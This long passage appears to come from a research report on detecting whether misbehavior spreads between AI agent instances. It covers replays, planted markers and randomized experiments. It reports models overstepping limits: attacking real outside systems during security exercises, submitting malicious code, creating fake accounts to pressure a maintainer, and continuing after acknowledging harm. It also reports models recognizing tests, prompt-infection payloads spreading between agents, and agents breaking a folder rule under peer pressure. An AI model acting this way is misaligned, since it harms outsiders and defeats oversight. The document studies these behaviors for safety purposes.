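The operator may be able to estimate both parts of the likelihood ratio without millions of runs. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability that the model would write that text at that point. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 25 percent each give about one in a million. The operator could calculate this once with A's note in B's context and once without it.

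The calculation covers only one place in the text. If B had 1,000 opportunities to write the file name, each with a probability of one in a million, the probability for the whole run is about one in 1,000. The result also depends on which place the operator chooses. Once B has written "I'll use the name from my plan", the name is almost certain to follow with or without A's note, because B's earlier words already contain it. The operator must therefore start from just before B read the note and consider the many ways the run could have continued.

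The model may have a 30 percent chance of suggesting that someone delete the unmatched rows, but a tiny chance of saying so in any particular 20 words. A low probability for those words is therefore evidence about who copied the sentence, but little evidence about whether B needed A to think of deleting rows. An outside investigator may not be able to calculate these probabilities, because that requires the same version of the model and the settings that controlled its random choices.

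### Planted markers and paraphrase

An operator can avoid most of this uncertainty by planting text that no copy would produce on its own. A random string of 12 lowercase letters and digits has about 4.7 billion billion possible values. If the company puts one in the notes file and the same string appears in B's output, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The test of the mini-SWE-agent containers used the same principle.

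Markers can also show the route text took if the company gives each reader a version of the file with a different string. If B's string later appeared in the context of an AI instance that had never opened the file, the text would almost certainly have passed through B or through something B wrote. If every reader got the same string, it would show only that the text had come from the file.

The company has to plant the markers before the incident, and a random string in a work file might make some copies suspect a test and behave differently. A marker also shows only that text traveled, not that it influenced anyone. For example, B might copy the whole notes file into its own folder, marker included, and delete rows for reasons unrelated to the notes.

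A missing marker proves much less than a present one, because agents often rewrite what they read. If the marker has a 50 percent chance of surviving each time an agent passes on the advice, only about 3 percent of chains still have it after five steps, though the advice itself may survive all five.

In another of Cai and colleagues' test cases, a web page contained a hidden instruction to include a confidential patient note in a research memo and rewrite it in polished language. The agent did so, and no exact passage from the note survived. NeuroTaint could still connect the two texts by their meaning, because a memo about computer security would not normally mention a patient's cancer treatment. A match in meaning is much weaker evidence of influence when copies of one model work on the same task. Two copies stuck on the same problem may both write, in different words, that deleting the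 unmatched rows solves it, even if neither has read the other's note.

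## What can replaying an agent's run show?

A planted marker can prove that copy A's note reached copy B, but not that B deleted rows because of it. To test this, the operator can return B to the moment before it opened the notes file and run it many times from there, with the note in some runs and without it in others. Rerunning an instance from a recorded point is called a replay. A replay comes closer than any log to the counterfactual definition of contagion, and it avoids the confounding that affects comparisons between instances that read the note and instances that didn't. If B has a hard batch, it has the same batch in every replay, so difficulty can't explain a difference between the runs with the note and the runs without it.

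### Setting up a replay

Suppose B opened the file at 01:15 and deleted 14 rows at 01:22. The operator would proceed as follows:

1. Restore B's context, files and database to their state just before 01:15, with the same weights, software and settings.
2. Make a second version that is identical except that the notes file lacks A's advice.
3. Run each version many times, and seal every run off from the others so that the replays can't influence one another.
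4. Count the runs in which B deletes records. Whoever or whatever does the counting should not see which version a run came from.
5. Compare the two failure rates.

The result depends on where the replay starts. By 01:20, B may have written in its own reasoning that deleting the rows would work. If the operator removed the note only then, the idea would still be in B's context, and the note would seem to have had no effect. If the replay starts hours earlier, B may not open the file in many of the runs, which dilutes the measured effect of reading it.

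The operator also has to decide what to put in the note's place. An empty file may lead B to look for help elsewhere. With a harmless note of the same length, B still reads a note, and only the content changes. A third option is to keep the advice but attribute it to an employee. If B follows it just as often, A's note still caused the deletion, but B was responding to the advice, not to its coming from another agent. If B also read the same advice from copy C, the operator has to remove both notes.

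Replays could settle the example of the 1,000 copies without rerunning the whole night. The operator would return each of the 500 readers to the moment before reading and run it once with the advice removed. About 10 deletions, instead of the original 50, would point to the notes as the cause, while about 50 would point to the hard batches. The operator could also repair the batches in some replays to see how many deletions needed both the hard batch and the note.

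### How many replays are enough

Suppose B deletes records in 40 of 100 replays with the note and in 5 of 100 without it. The difference is 35 percentage points. For n replays of each version and failure rates p₁ and p₀, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n],

which here is about 10.5 points. The true difference therefore probably lies between 24.5 and 45.5 points, and chance is not a serious explanation. Halving the margin would take four times as many replays.

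Small effects are much harder to detect. If a note raises the failure rate from 2 to 3 percent, the operator needs about 3,800 replays of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Such a note could still matter, because it would cause about 100 extra failures among 10,000 readers.

It also takes many replays to show that B would almost never have failed by itself. If the spontaneous failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n replays is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 1,000, this probability falls to 5 percent at about 3,000 replays, so the operator needs that many without a failure to conclude that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one replay fails, the operator needs about 4,700 in total.

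Full reruns can take a long time. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. The runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 10 hours each, 3,000 full reruns would take 30,000 hours. Starting just before the exposure takes far less time if the failure follows quickly.

These margins apply only to B as it was at 01:15. A thousand replays from that point reveal little about a copy with another batch. Anthropic similarly notes that when a model is questioned at selected moments in a transcript, asking again at the same moments adds little precision because the answers are highly correlated. For an estimate for the whole fleet, it is better to replay 500 readers once each than one reader 500 times.

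### The average effect and the original run

Replays measure how much the note changes B's behavior on average, but they don't directly show what B would have done that night without the note. B acts partly at random, so the original run was one of many that could have happened.

The two rates do limit the probability that B's actual deletion needed the note. Suppose that, of 100 possible runs, 40 end in deletion with the note and 5 without it. At most 5 of the 40 would also have ended in deletion without the note, so at least 35 needed it. The probability is therefore at least 35/40, or 87.5 percent. It could be as high as 100 percent, if the note would have prevented deletion in all 5 runs that end in deletion without it.

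With a weaker effect, the limits are too wide to be of much use. If the rates are 40 and 30 percent, the probability that the actual deletion needed the note could be anywhere from 25 to 100 percent. It is exactly 25 percent if the note never prevents a deletion. But a note can easily have effects in both directions, for example by tempting B in some runs and alerting it to a bad idea in others. (All of this takes the measured rates as exact.)

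A single run can make a model's judgment look better than it is. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into other people's systems, eventually realized that they were real, and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run, the model continued its attack most of the time, and Anthropic concluded that the good ending may have been luck.

### Why temperature zero does not make a run repeatable

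The same context often produces different text even when an operator tries to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At zero, the program always chooses the most probable token, which should make the text identical every time.

The first reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A language model performs billions of such additions for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the model then generates every later token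 from different text.

The rounding error changes only if the order of the additions changes. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are, and the software often splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes because that is faster. So the same request can give different results at 3 a.m. and at noon.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in September 2025, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They asked a large open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City.

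They fixed this by rewriting the main calculations so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the fix made generation slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent with a similar method. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server instead generates text at full speed, then checks it with a fixed order of addition and redoes any part that might have come out differently.

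Other work on the same server can change the rounding in an instance's calculations, and therefore what it writes, without any communication between instances. There is no particular reason to expect these changes to favor misbehavior, and they hardly matter for the average effect, because ordinary replays are random anyway. If the operator runs the two versions side by side on the same servers, rounding also affects both alike. Exact repeatability does matter for questions about one particular run.

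### Replaying with the same random numbers

If the operator can also reproduce the random numbers behind B's choices, it becomes possible to ask what B would have done without the note but with the same luck. The Gumbel-max method offers a way to do this. For each possible token i, with probability pᵢ, the program draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and calculates

score = log pᵢ + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ).

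It then picks the token with the highest score. Over many draws, it picks each token in proportion to its probability. The formula separates the model's probabilities, pᵢ, from the random noise, gᵢ, so the operator can change the probabilities by removing the note while keeping the noise the same.

Suppose B's next step is either to delete the rows or to report the problem. The chance of deleting is 40 percent with the note and 5 percent without it. The draws were g = 1.9 for deleting and g = 0.2 for reporting. With the note, the scores are 0.98 and −0.31, so B deletes the rows. Without it, they are −1.10 and 0.15, so B reports the problem. With these draws, B deletes the rows only if the note is present. If the draw for deleting had been 3.5, B would have deleted them either way.

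Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed the method for counterfactual questions in 2019, and two groups, led by Ivi Chatzi and Shauli Ravfogel, applied it to language models in 2024. The method is attractive partly because the choice can switch only to an option that has become more probable relative to the original choice. This restriction seems reasonable, but it is an assumption about how chance works in the model, and replays can't test it.

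A slightly larger example shows why. With the note, B asks for help 20 percent of the time, deletes rows 40 percent and reports the problem 40 percent. Without it, the figures are 50, 40 and 10. Under Gumbel-max sampling, 23 percent of the runs that ended in deletion with the note would have ended differently without it. Another common method lays the three options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, in that order, and picks whichever one a random point lands on. Under that method, the figure is 75 percent. Ordinary replays can't show which figure is right, however many are run, because both methods produce the same percentages with and without the note. The answer depends on how the original software turned random numbers into choices, so the operator should use the same procedure.

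A definite answer also requires the original software to have saved its random numbers, or the starting value that generates them. If it didn't, the operator can draw many sets of random numbers that would have produced what B actually wrote, replay the run without the note using each set, and count how often the outcome changes. This gives only a probability that the original run would have ended differently without the note.

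A harder problem is that after the first changed word, the same random numbers may no longer affect the same choices. Suppose B writes a longer plan without the note, so its 50th token falls in a different sentence. The random number that originally helped to choose a file name may now help to choose a comma. A failure hours after the exposure depends on thousands of such choices, so the method is most convincing when the decision comes soon after the message. Before using it, the operator should replay the run unchanged and check that it reproduces the original exactly. If it doesn't, a different ending without the note may have nothing to do with the note.

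### What a replay cannot restore

Web pages that B looked up may have changed since the original run, and sending B back to attack a live system would be unacceptable. The operator can play back the recorded answers to B's requests, but no recorded answer exists if B asks for something new, which it will do if removing the note changes its behavior. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore had another model invent plausible answers. How well such a replay works depends on how well that model imitates the outside world, including any other agents in it.

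Some of the agent's own state may be gone too. When a long run fills up the context, the software often replaces most of it with a summary, a step called compaction. In one of the incidents, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility was close to zero before the second compaction and about 40 percent just after it. So an agent replayed from a summary may behave rather differently from one that had the full context.

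The original model may be unavailable, because companies retire models and may never give outsiders access. Wijk and colleagues, for example, could not query the OpenAI model whose transcripts they studied. A newer version is a poor substitute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated security exercises for AISI, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent.

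Models may also notice that they are in a replay. In the same exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated in 89 percent of runs, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 percent for the other models. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, while one that believes its victims are simulated may be more willing to attack them.

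B's suspicion can also distort the comparison. Suppose that B becomes suspicious in 30 percent of replays of each version, and that it then always behaves well. If B would otherwise misbehave in 40 percent of replays with the note and 5 percent without it, the measured rates become 28 and 3.5 percent, and the measured effect of the note shrinks from 35 points to 24.5. The distortion is worse if the edit looks odd, because the rate of suspicion then differs between the two versions.

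### The replays of the UK AISI incident

The most thorough public replays of an incident concern one at AISI. In July 2026, the institute was testing models on security exercises that required retrieving a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, and the models had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

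Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it took the maintainer for part of the exercise. They went back to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code and had the usual software summarize its work so far. The summary described real people as "personas", so they made the wording neutral and then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the exercise did not cover this person, and that an attack would have real consequences. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another model simulated the results of its actions. They ran 225 of these replays for each model, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification from 0 to 16.

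Once about four of the clarifications were in place, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack, either preparing it or carrying it out, in every replay. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for three models, including Mythos 5. Either way, asking copy B whether it would have deleted the rows without the note may be an unreliable way to diagnose contagion, whereas a replay tests B's behavior directly.

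Anthropic's replays in September had found much the same. In the software package case, stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In replays, it proceeded much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, which suggests that this information would have made the attack less likely.

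Newer models did better in both sets of tests, but the reason is uncertain. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think they can't separate the two explanations, because the newer Anthropic models were also much better at recognizing when their conduct was being tested.

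AISI's edits all concerned the maintainer, the internet or the limits of the exercise. None varied contact between instances, although Anderson notes that Mythos 5 instances coordinated across runs and used accounts that other agents had created. The replays also began after the model had set up an account and posted a first booby-trapped message, so they measured whether it would continue an attack, which models do more readily than start one. Because Mythos 5 continued in every replay without the explicit prohibition, these replays could not have shown that another agent's encouragement made it more likely to continue.

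To test for contagion, researchers would have to replay a run repeatedly from the moment before the instance first came across another instance's repository or account, with and without what it found there, and compare how often it went on to attack. Replaying the four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment could not test for contagion, because each run involved a single instance with no other agents to influence it.

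The best evidence on this question comes from AISI's separate set of 100 simulated exercises, in which Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60 percent of runs. Each run started with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task, which put Mythos 5 in a position much like that of a stuck copy in a fleet. Mythos 5 evidently didn't need encouragement from other agents to attack outsiders, so a shared trigger could have produced several of the nine bad runs without any contact. But contact may still have caused more bad runs or made the attacks more effective, for example by saving an instance from having to create an account. Replaying one instance at a time would capture only part of that effect, because it holds the other agents' messages fixed even when those agents would have answered differently.

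## How can randomized experiments detect influence between agents?

An experiment on groups can show how a whole group would have behaved, which replaying agents one at a time can't. The operator randomly decides which agents receive a bad plan, or which groups can communicate, and then counts failures. Because the assignment is random, hard batches and other hidden differences can't systematically favor one side of the comparison.

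The usual randomized trial doesn't work here because it assumes there is no interference, meaning that treating one unit never affects another unit's outcome. Suppose a company gives a plan for deleting records to half of the copies that share a notes file. Later, 45 percent of the copies given the plan have deleted records, compared with 11 percent of the others. An ordinary trial would estimate the plan's effect as 34 percentage points. But some of the others may have picked up the plan from the notes, and only 2 percent might have deleted records if no copy had been given it. In that case, the trial would understate the harm and miss the contagion.

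### Direct, indirect and total effects

Vaccine researchers face the same difficulty, because a vaccine can protect people who never received it. In 2008 the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined the separate effects and described an experiment that can measure them. The experiment randomly assigns each group a share of members to treat, then randomly picks those members. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that this design relies on partial interference, meaning that people can affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial of this kind in Honduras, which randomly assigned each village a "dosage", the share of households to treat, and then chose households within it.

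For agents, the operator could seed 0, 25 or 50 percent of each group with the bad plan, by writing it into their contexts, and keep the groups completely separate. Suppose the failure rates are as follows:

| Share of group seeded | Seeded members who fail | Unseeded members who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 2% |
| 25% | 40% | 5% |
| 50% | 45% | 11% |

The indirect effect compares unseeded members of seeded groups with members of groups that have no seeds. It is 5 − 2 = 3 points at 25 percent seeding and 11 − 2 = 9 points at 50 percent. The direct effect compares seeded and unseeded members of the same groups, and is 35 and 34 points. The total effect compares seeded members with members of groups that have no seeds. It is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, 38 and 43 points. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* also lists an overall effect, the change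 in the failure rate of the whole group. That rate rises from 2 percent with no seeds to 13.75 percent at 25 percent seeding and 28 percent at 50 percent, so the overall effects are 11.75 and 26 points.

The indirect effect is contagion by the counterfactual definition, since these agents would have behaved well if nobody had seeded their neighbors. The effect doesn't show whether the seeded agents persuaded the others or blocked their work by deleting rows they needed.

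In a group of 100 with 25 seeds, the 3-percentage-point increase amounts to 2.25 extra failures among the 75 unseeded members. Ten seeded members misbehave, so each leads to about 0.2 further failures on average, and the plan would soon stop spreading. With 50 seeds, the average is also about 0.2. But an unseeded member's extra risk triples when the number of seeds doubles, perhaps because two messages persuade an agent much better than one.

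### When the groups overlap

Real networks seldom divide into separate groups. If each agent can be influenced by its own set of contacts, those sets overlap, and *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* notes that the two-stage design may then be unworkable. In *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, Aronow and Samii (2013) proposed a more general method and applied it to a program against conflict in American middle schools. The method starts with an exposure mapping, a rule that sorts units by what they and their contacts received. For example, agents could be sorted by whether they were seeded and whether any of their contacts were, which makes four categories.

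Comparing the categories directly would bring confounding back. If the operator seeds each agent with a probability of 25 percent, an agent with two contacts has a 56 percent chance (0.75²) of having no seeded contact, while an agent with ten contacts has a 5.6 percent chance. The agents without seeded contacts would therefore mostly be agents with few contacts, which may also have easier work. But the operator ran the lottery and can calculate these probabilities exactly. Aronow and Samii correct for them by weighting each result:

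average outcome in category d = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ / πᵢ(d).

The sum covers the units that ended up in category d, Yᵢ is a unit's outcome, and πᵢ(d) is the probability that the lottery would put it in that category. An agent with ten contacts, none of them seeded, gets a weight of about 18 because it also represents similar agents that did have a seeded contact. The method fails when the probability is practically zero. An agent with 50 contacts has less than a one-in-a-million chance of having no seeded one, and the whole fleet has the same problem if every agent reads the same file.

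The mapping may also be wrong, for example because it ignores contacts of contacts. *A General Exposure-Mapping-Agnostic Framework for Causal Inference under Interference* (2026) aims to do without a fixed mapping, and it cites a recent paper on the impossibility of testing whether a mapping is correct.

Another approach is to divide the network into clusters with many links inside and few between them, and give every member of a cluster the same treatment. Most of an agent's contacts then receive the same treatment as the agent. In 2017, Martin Saveski and colleagues used this approach to test for interference at LinkedIn. For each product change, they ran two experiments at once, one that randomized individual users and one that randomized whole clusters. Without interference, both should give the same estimate apart from chance. The researchers tested two product changes and found evidence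 of interference, which meant that LinkedIn's standard trials could be biased.

For the bad plan, an experiment on individual agents estimated an effect of 34 percentage points. Suppose a cluster experiment finds that 55 percent of agents fail in groups where everyone has the plan, compared with 2 percent in groups where nobody does. Its estimate is 53 points, and the 19-point difference between the two estimates shows that agents are influencing each other. Researchers can run this test without knowing who influenced whom. But if the clusters don't match the channels through which agents actually influence each other, influence leaks between treated and untreated agents in both experiments, and the estimates may agree despite the interference.

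The best-known experiment on influence between people ran on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a message that encouraged them to vote and showed pictures of friends who had clicked "I Voted". About 600,000 saw the message without the pictures, and another 600,000 saw no message. Robert Bond and colleagues checked a sample of users against public voting records and estimated in a 2012 paper that the message with pictures produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 more through other people. Each close friend who received the message with pictures made a user about 0.22 percent more likely to vote.

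Since 98 percent of users had received the message with pictures, nearly everyone in the no-message group had friends who had seen it. Comparing the two groups could therefore measure only the direct effect. To measure the indirect effect, the researchers had to compare people according to which group their close friends had been randomly assigned to. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, and voting again rose among recipients and their close friends.

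### Varying the trigger and the contact

A seeding experiment shows whether a planted plan can spread. To find out how much of an incident came from a common cause, the operator has to vary the trigger as well. The simplest way is a two-by-two design, which randomly gives each group solvable or impossible tasks and, separately, opens or closes the channels between its members. Nobody plants anything. Suppose the failure rates are these:

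| | Contact closed | Contact open |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks | 0.5% | 1% |
| Impossible tasks | 6% | 20% |

With contact closed, impossible tasks raise the failure rate by 5.5 points. Agents can't influence each other in this condition, so the increase comes from the common cause alone. Opening contact raises the failure rate by 0.5 points when the tasks are solvable and by 14 points when they are impossible. The 13.5-point difference is the interaction, the part of the effect that requires both the trigger and contact. If the impossible tasks were the whole explanation, opening contact would not change the failure rate for either kind of task.

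Opening a channel can also have effects other than spreading bad advice. Agents may give one another honest help, which lowers the failure rate, or lose time reading. A third version of the channel would help, in which agents can read only notes from earlier groups that had solvable tasks. If failures rise only when the notes come from the agents' own group, the increase is due to the content of the notes rather than to reading itself.

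No published experiment with AI agents has used this full design on a large fleet. In most experiments so far, researchers planted an idea in one agent and watched whether others adopted it. The control groups in these experiments vary a lot in quality.

### Planted ideas

The first experiments, in 2024, used attacks that copied themselves. In *Agent Smith*, Xiangming Gu and colleagues planted a manipulated image in one agent's memory and simulated its spread through up to a million agents. In *Prompt Infection*, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari used text that instructed each agent to pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that such attacks often relied on shared memory that stored everything word for word, so the software did the copying and no agent had to be persuaded. Such unusual images and text would almost never appear in an agent that hadn't received them, so a no-contact control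 would have added little.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether agents would adopt an idea and pass it on in their own words. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end. Agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted "AI supremacy", the belief that AI systems should dominate humans. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not, although milder ideas spread in nearly all the models. Fewer agents adopted an idea when it could reach them only through an intermediary, as one would expect if ideas spread through messages.

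In their companion experiment, agents met briefly in pairs, and some payloads demanded actions, such as deleting a user's files. With these payloads, the first agent infected 61 percent of the agents it met. Of those it infected, 88 percent saved the payload in the file that the software loads into every session's instructions, and they passed it on in 55 percent of their meetings. Those that saved it elsewhere passed it on in only 17 percent, mostly because they never brought it up. The agents chose where to save the payload, so part of that gap may reflect how convinced they were. Overall, infected agents passed it on in about 50 percent of meetings, so R would exceed 1 if each met more than two susceptible agents.

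Ideas seem to spread less easily between agents outside the laboratory. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the idea on, and agents that believed they were on social media distrusted it. The researchers' usual payloads failed to spread on a copy of Moltbook that they built. They found several attempts to spread payloads on the real Moltbook, but none was very successful.

Their main results include no groups without an infected agent. This hardly matters for AI supremacy, because an agent writing a text-processing program is very unlikely to declare itself part of a "sovereign network" unprompted. It matters more for AI welfare, one of the milder ideas. Before the end of each run, the software warned the agents that they were about to lose their contexts and told them to write down what was important to them. This warning could lead several agents to think about AI welfare independently,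 which would make it a common cause.

### Why silence is not enough of a control

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can pass on a preference without mentioning it, using both a no-contact control and a better one. For each of the thousand three-digit numbers, they told a small Qwen model that it loved the number and measured whether this made it more likely to name a certain animal as its favorite. The number 613, for example, made it more likely to name lions. They then arranged six agents in a chain and told the first to love one of the ten most effective numbers and to spread that love along the chain. They excluded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, then asked every agent for its favorite animal.

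Averaged over the ten chosen numbers, the first agent named lions 427 times as often as an agent that had had no conversation, and the sixth named them 3.1 times as often. But conversations about ten random numbers, which the researchers also ran, increased the naming of lions too. Compared with the random numbers, the chosen numbers made the first agent name lions 20 times as often and the sixth twice as often. Using only the no-contact control would have overstated the effect of the particular number on the first agent by a factor of about 21, because the estimate would have included the effect of talking about any number.

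The experiment tested ten animals. For the first three agents in the chain, the chosen numbers had a significantly larger effect than random ones in 29 of 30 comparisons. By the sixth agent, this was true for only three animals. The chosen numbers therefore influenced the agents, but the influence faded along the chain. All six agents were copies of one model, and the link between a number and an animal differs between models, so this kind of contagion depends on shared weights.

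The same comparison matters for the paper's most worrying result, which concerns truthfulness. In a chain of three agents, the last agent averaged 73.8 percent on a test of common misconceptions after conversations about "deceitful" numbers and 74.2 percent after conversations about "truthful" ones. The 0.4-point difference was statistically significant, but the model scored 78.7 percent with no conversation. Talking about either kind of number lowered the score by more than 4 points, roughly ten times the difference between the two kinds.

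### When coin flips look contagious

Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, studied agents that judge one another's work. Each agent chose among five ways of answering, such as working step by step or citing evidence, and started with a weight for each. Another agent compared two of its answers. The winning method's weight rose by 8 percent and the losing method's fell by 4 percent. After 20 rounds, Liu measured contagion as

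γ = (size of the change in the weights) / (size of the original weights).

With three copies of a DeepSeek model, γ averaged 0.20, and Liu concluded that the judges' preferences were spreading.

The formula ignores the direction of the change, so any drift counts as contagion. If five equal weights of 20 percent become 28, 20, 20, 16 and 16 percent, γ is 0.22. Liu checked for this by replacing the judges with coin flips, a good control because a coin has no preferences to pass on. In one comparison, the coin flips averaged 0.134 and the real judges 0.202 (p = 0.18). In another, with judges from three companies, the coin flips scored higher, at 0.169 against 0.149 for the real judges (p = 0.59). Neither difference was statistically significant.

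Liu argues that contagion still shows up in the network as a whole, based on the spectral radius, a measure of growth calculated from all the γ values. A radius above 1 is supposed to indicate a cascade, and the three DeepSeek copies had a radius of 1.39. But the calculation sets each agent's influence on itself to 1, so any positive γ between the agents pushes the radius above 1, as Liu acknowledges. For example, if all six γ values were 0.2, the radius would be 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. The coin flips also had a radius above 1, at about 1.19.

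In another test, which was run only once, Liu removed the instructions that gave the judges different preferences, and the average γ rose from 0.15 to 0.25. Liu takes this as a sign that tendencies built into the models drive the contagion. If that is right, the effect looks more like a common cause than contagion, because judges with the same built-in taste would push every agent in the same direction even if the agents learned nothing from one another.

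Later that month, *The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) audited measures of this kind, including the one from *Contagion Networks*. Its new measure divides how far agents' answers depart from an even spread across the categories by the same figure for isolated agents, so a score of 1 means that contact made no difference. In a simulation, the apparent contagion among agents working with images came entirely from random shifts that the simulator added to their answers. These agents scored 1.40 with the shifts switched on and 0.87 with them off, close to the 0.84 scored by agents working with text. With the shifts on, even image agents that could not communicate scored about 1.5.

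In text-based tests with real models, the ratios were 0.998 and 1.025 for DeepSeek agents with identical instructions and 1.017 for GPT-4o-mini. The software periodically moved each agent's distribution of answers 30 percent of the way toward the group average, so the agents did not really converse. The ratio fell to 0.88 when the agents had different personalities, but averaging pulls different answers together whatever the agents are like.

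GPT-4o-mini scored 1.72 with real images, which Liu counts as a genuine discovery. However, the baseline for that ratio was isolated agents working with text. Without isolated agents that saw the same images, there is no way to tell whether contact or the images changed the answers, and the simulation had shown how misleading that omission can be. Liu's audit table lists only one of four measures as verified, the one behind the image experiments. The claim from *Contagion Networks* fails because of the coin flips, another measure never had a proper baseline, and a third varied between 0 and 15 across versions of the experiment.

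### Influence on agents that are already stuck

The experiment closest to the notes-file example comes from the security company Check Point. In *Peer pressure works on AI agents*, Laurmaa (2026) gave an agent a report that it could not finish without opening a forbidden folder. The right response was to say so and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a message board with prewritten updates from ten simulated teammates. Only one agent in each run was real, so interference between units could not occur, and the researchers could repeat each condition hundreds of times.

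The agent broke the rule less often when teammates argued for opening the folder. It did so in 33 percent of runs without such arguments, in 11 percent when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, and in 9 percent when they argued that the benefits outweighed the costs. But when teammates first promised to obey the rule and later reported that they had opened the folder, violations rose from 44 percent with no such reversals to 98 percent with eight. In more than 400 violations, the agent never gave a teammate's behavior as a reason, so an investigator who relied on agents' own explanations would have found no contagion.

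Every run had a message board, so the control removed the bad example but kept the contact between agents, which is the right comparison for this question. But every run also had the impossible task, so the experiment covers only the bottom row of the two-by-two table and can't show whether teammates would tempt an agent that could do its job honestly. The scripted teammates don't react, so the experiment measures susceptibility and not R. In a real group, an agent would have to break the rule before others could copy it.

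In two other experiments, all the agents are real. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes populations of copies of one model, where each copy supports one of two opinions and repeatedly reconsiders after seeing what the others think. Starting from an even split, a population settles on one opinion, but if enough copies start with the other, it can settle on that one instead. This didn't happen with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the same pair of opinions. A seeding experiment that tries only 25 and 50 percent could easily miss such a tipping point. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers gave one member of a hiring panel biased instructions for two rounds and then removed them. By then the rest of the panel had adopted the bias, and they kept it. Closing a channel halfway through an experiment therefore doesn't create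 a no-contact control.

### Limits of experiments on agents

A planted behavior may spread differently from one that arises naturally. Papadopoulos and colleagues bred their ideas over several generations to be as catchy as possible, which could exaggerate the risk. Their experiment could also understate it, because an agent has little reason to adopt a strange ideology and a strong one to copy a trick that gets its work done. Anderson suggests that their mild findings may partly show how hard it is to simulate realistic spread. One remedy is to plant only the trigger and let the agents produce the behavior themselves. The operator gives impossible tasks to a quarter of the agents in some groups and counts failures among the rest, whose tasks are solvable. Any increase over groups where everyone has solvable tasks must come from the other agents. The increase will probably be small if mainly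 stuck agents are susceptible.

Hidden channels can expose the control group to the treatment, which makes the measured effect too small. Suppose agents fail 2 percent of the time without another agent's advice and 11 percent with it, but one in five "isolated" agents receives the advice through a forgotten cache. The control group then fails 3.8 percent of the time, and the measured effect shrinks from 9 points to 7.2. The operator can check for such leaks by planting a different random marker in each group and looking for it in the other.

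Rare failures require very large experiments. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2 to 5 percent, the operator needs about 590 independent agents in each condition. Agents in the same group aren't independent, so the operator needs more of them. If each group has 15 agents and their failures have a correlation of 0.1, each condition needs 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4 times as many, or about 1,400 agents in 94 groups. Under the same assumptions, detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent takes about 56,000 agents in each condition.

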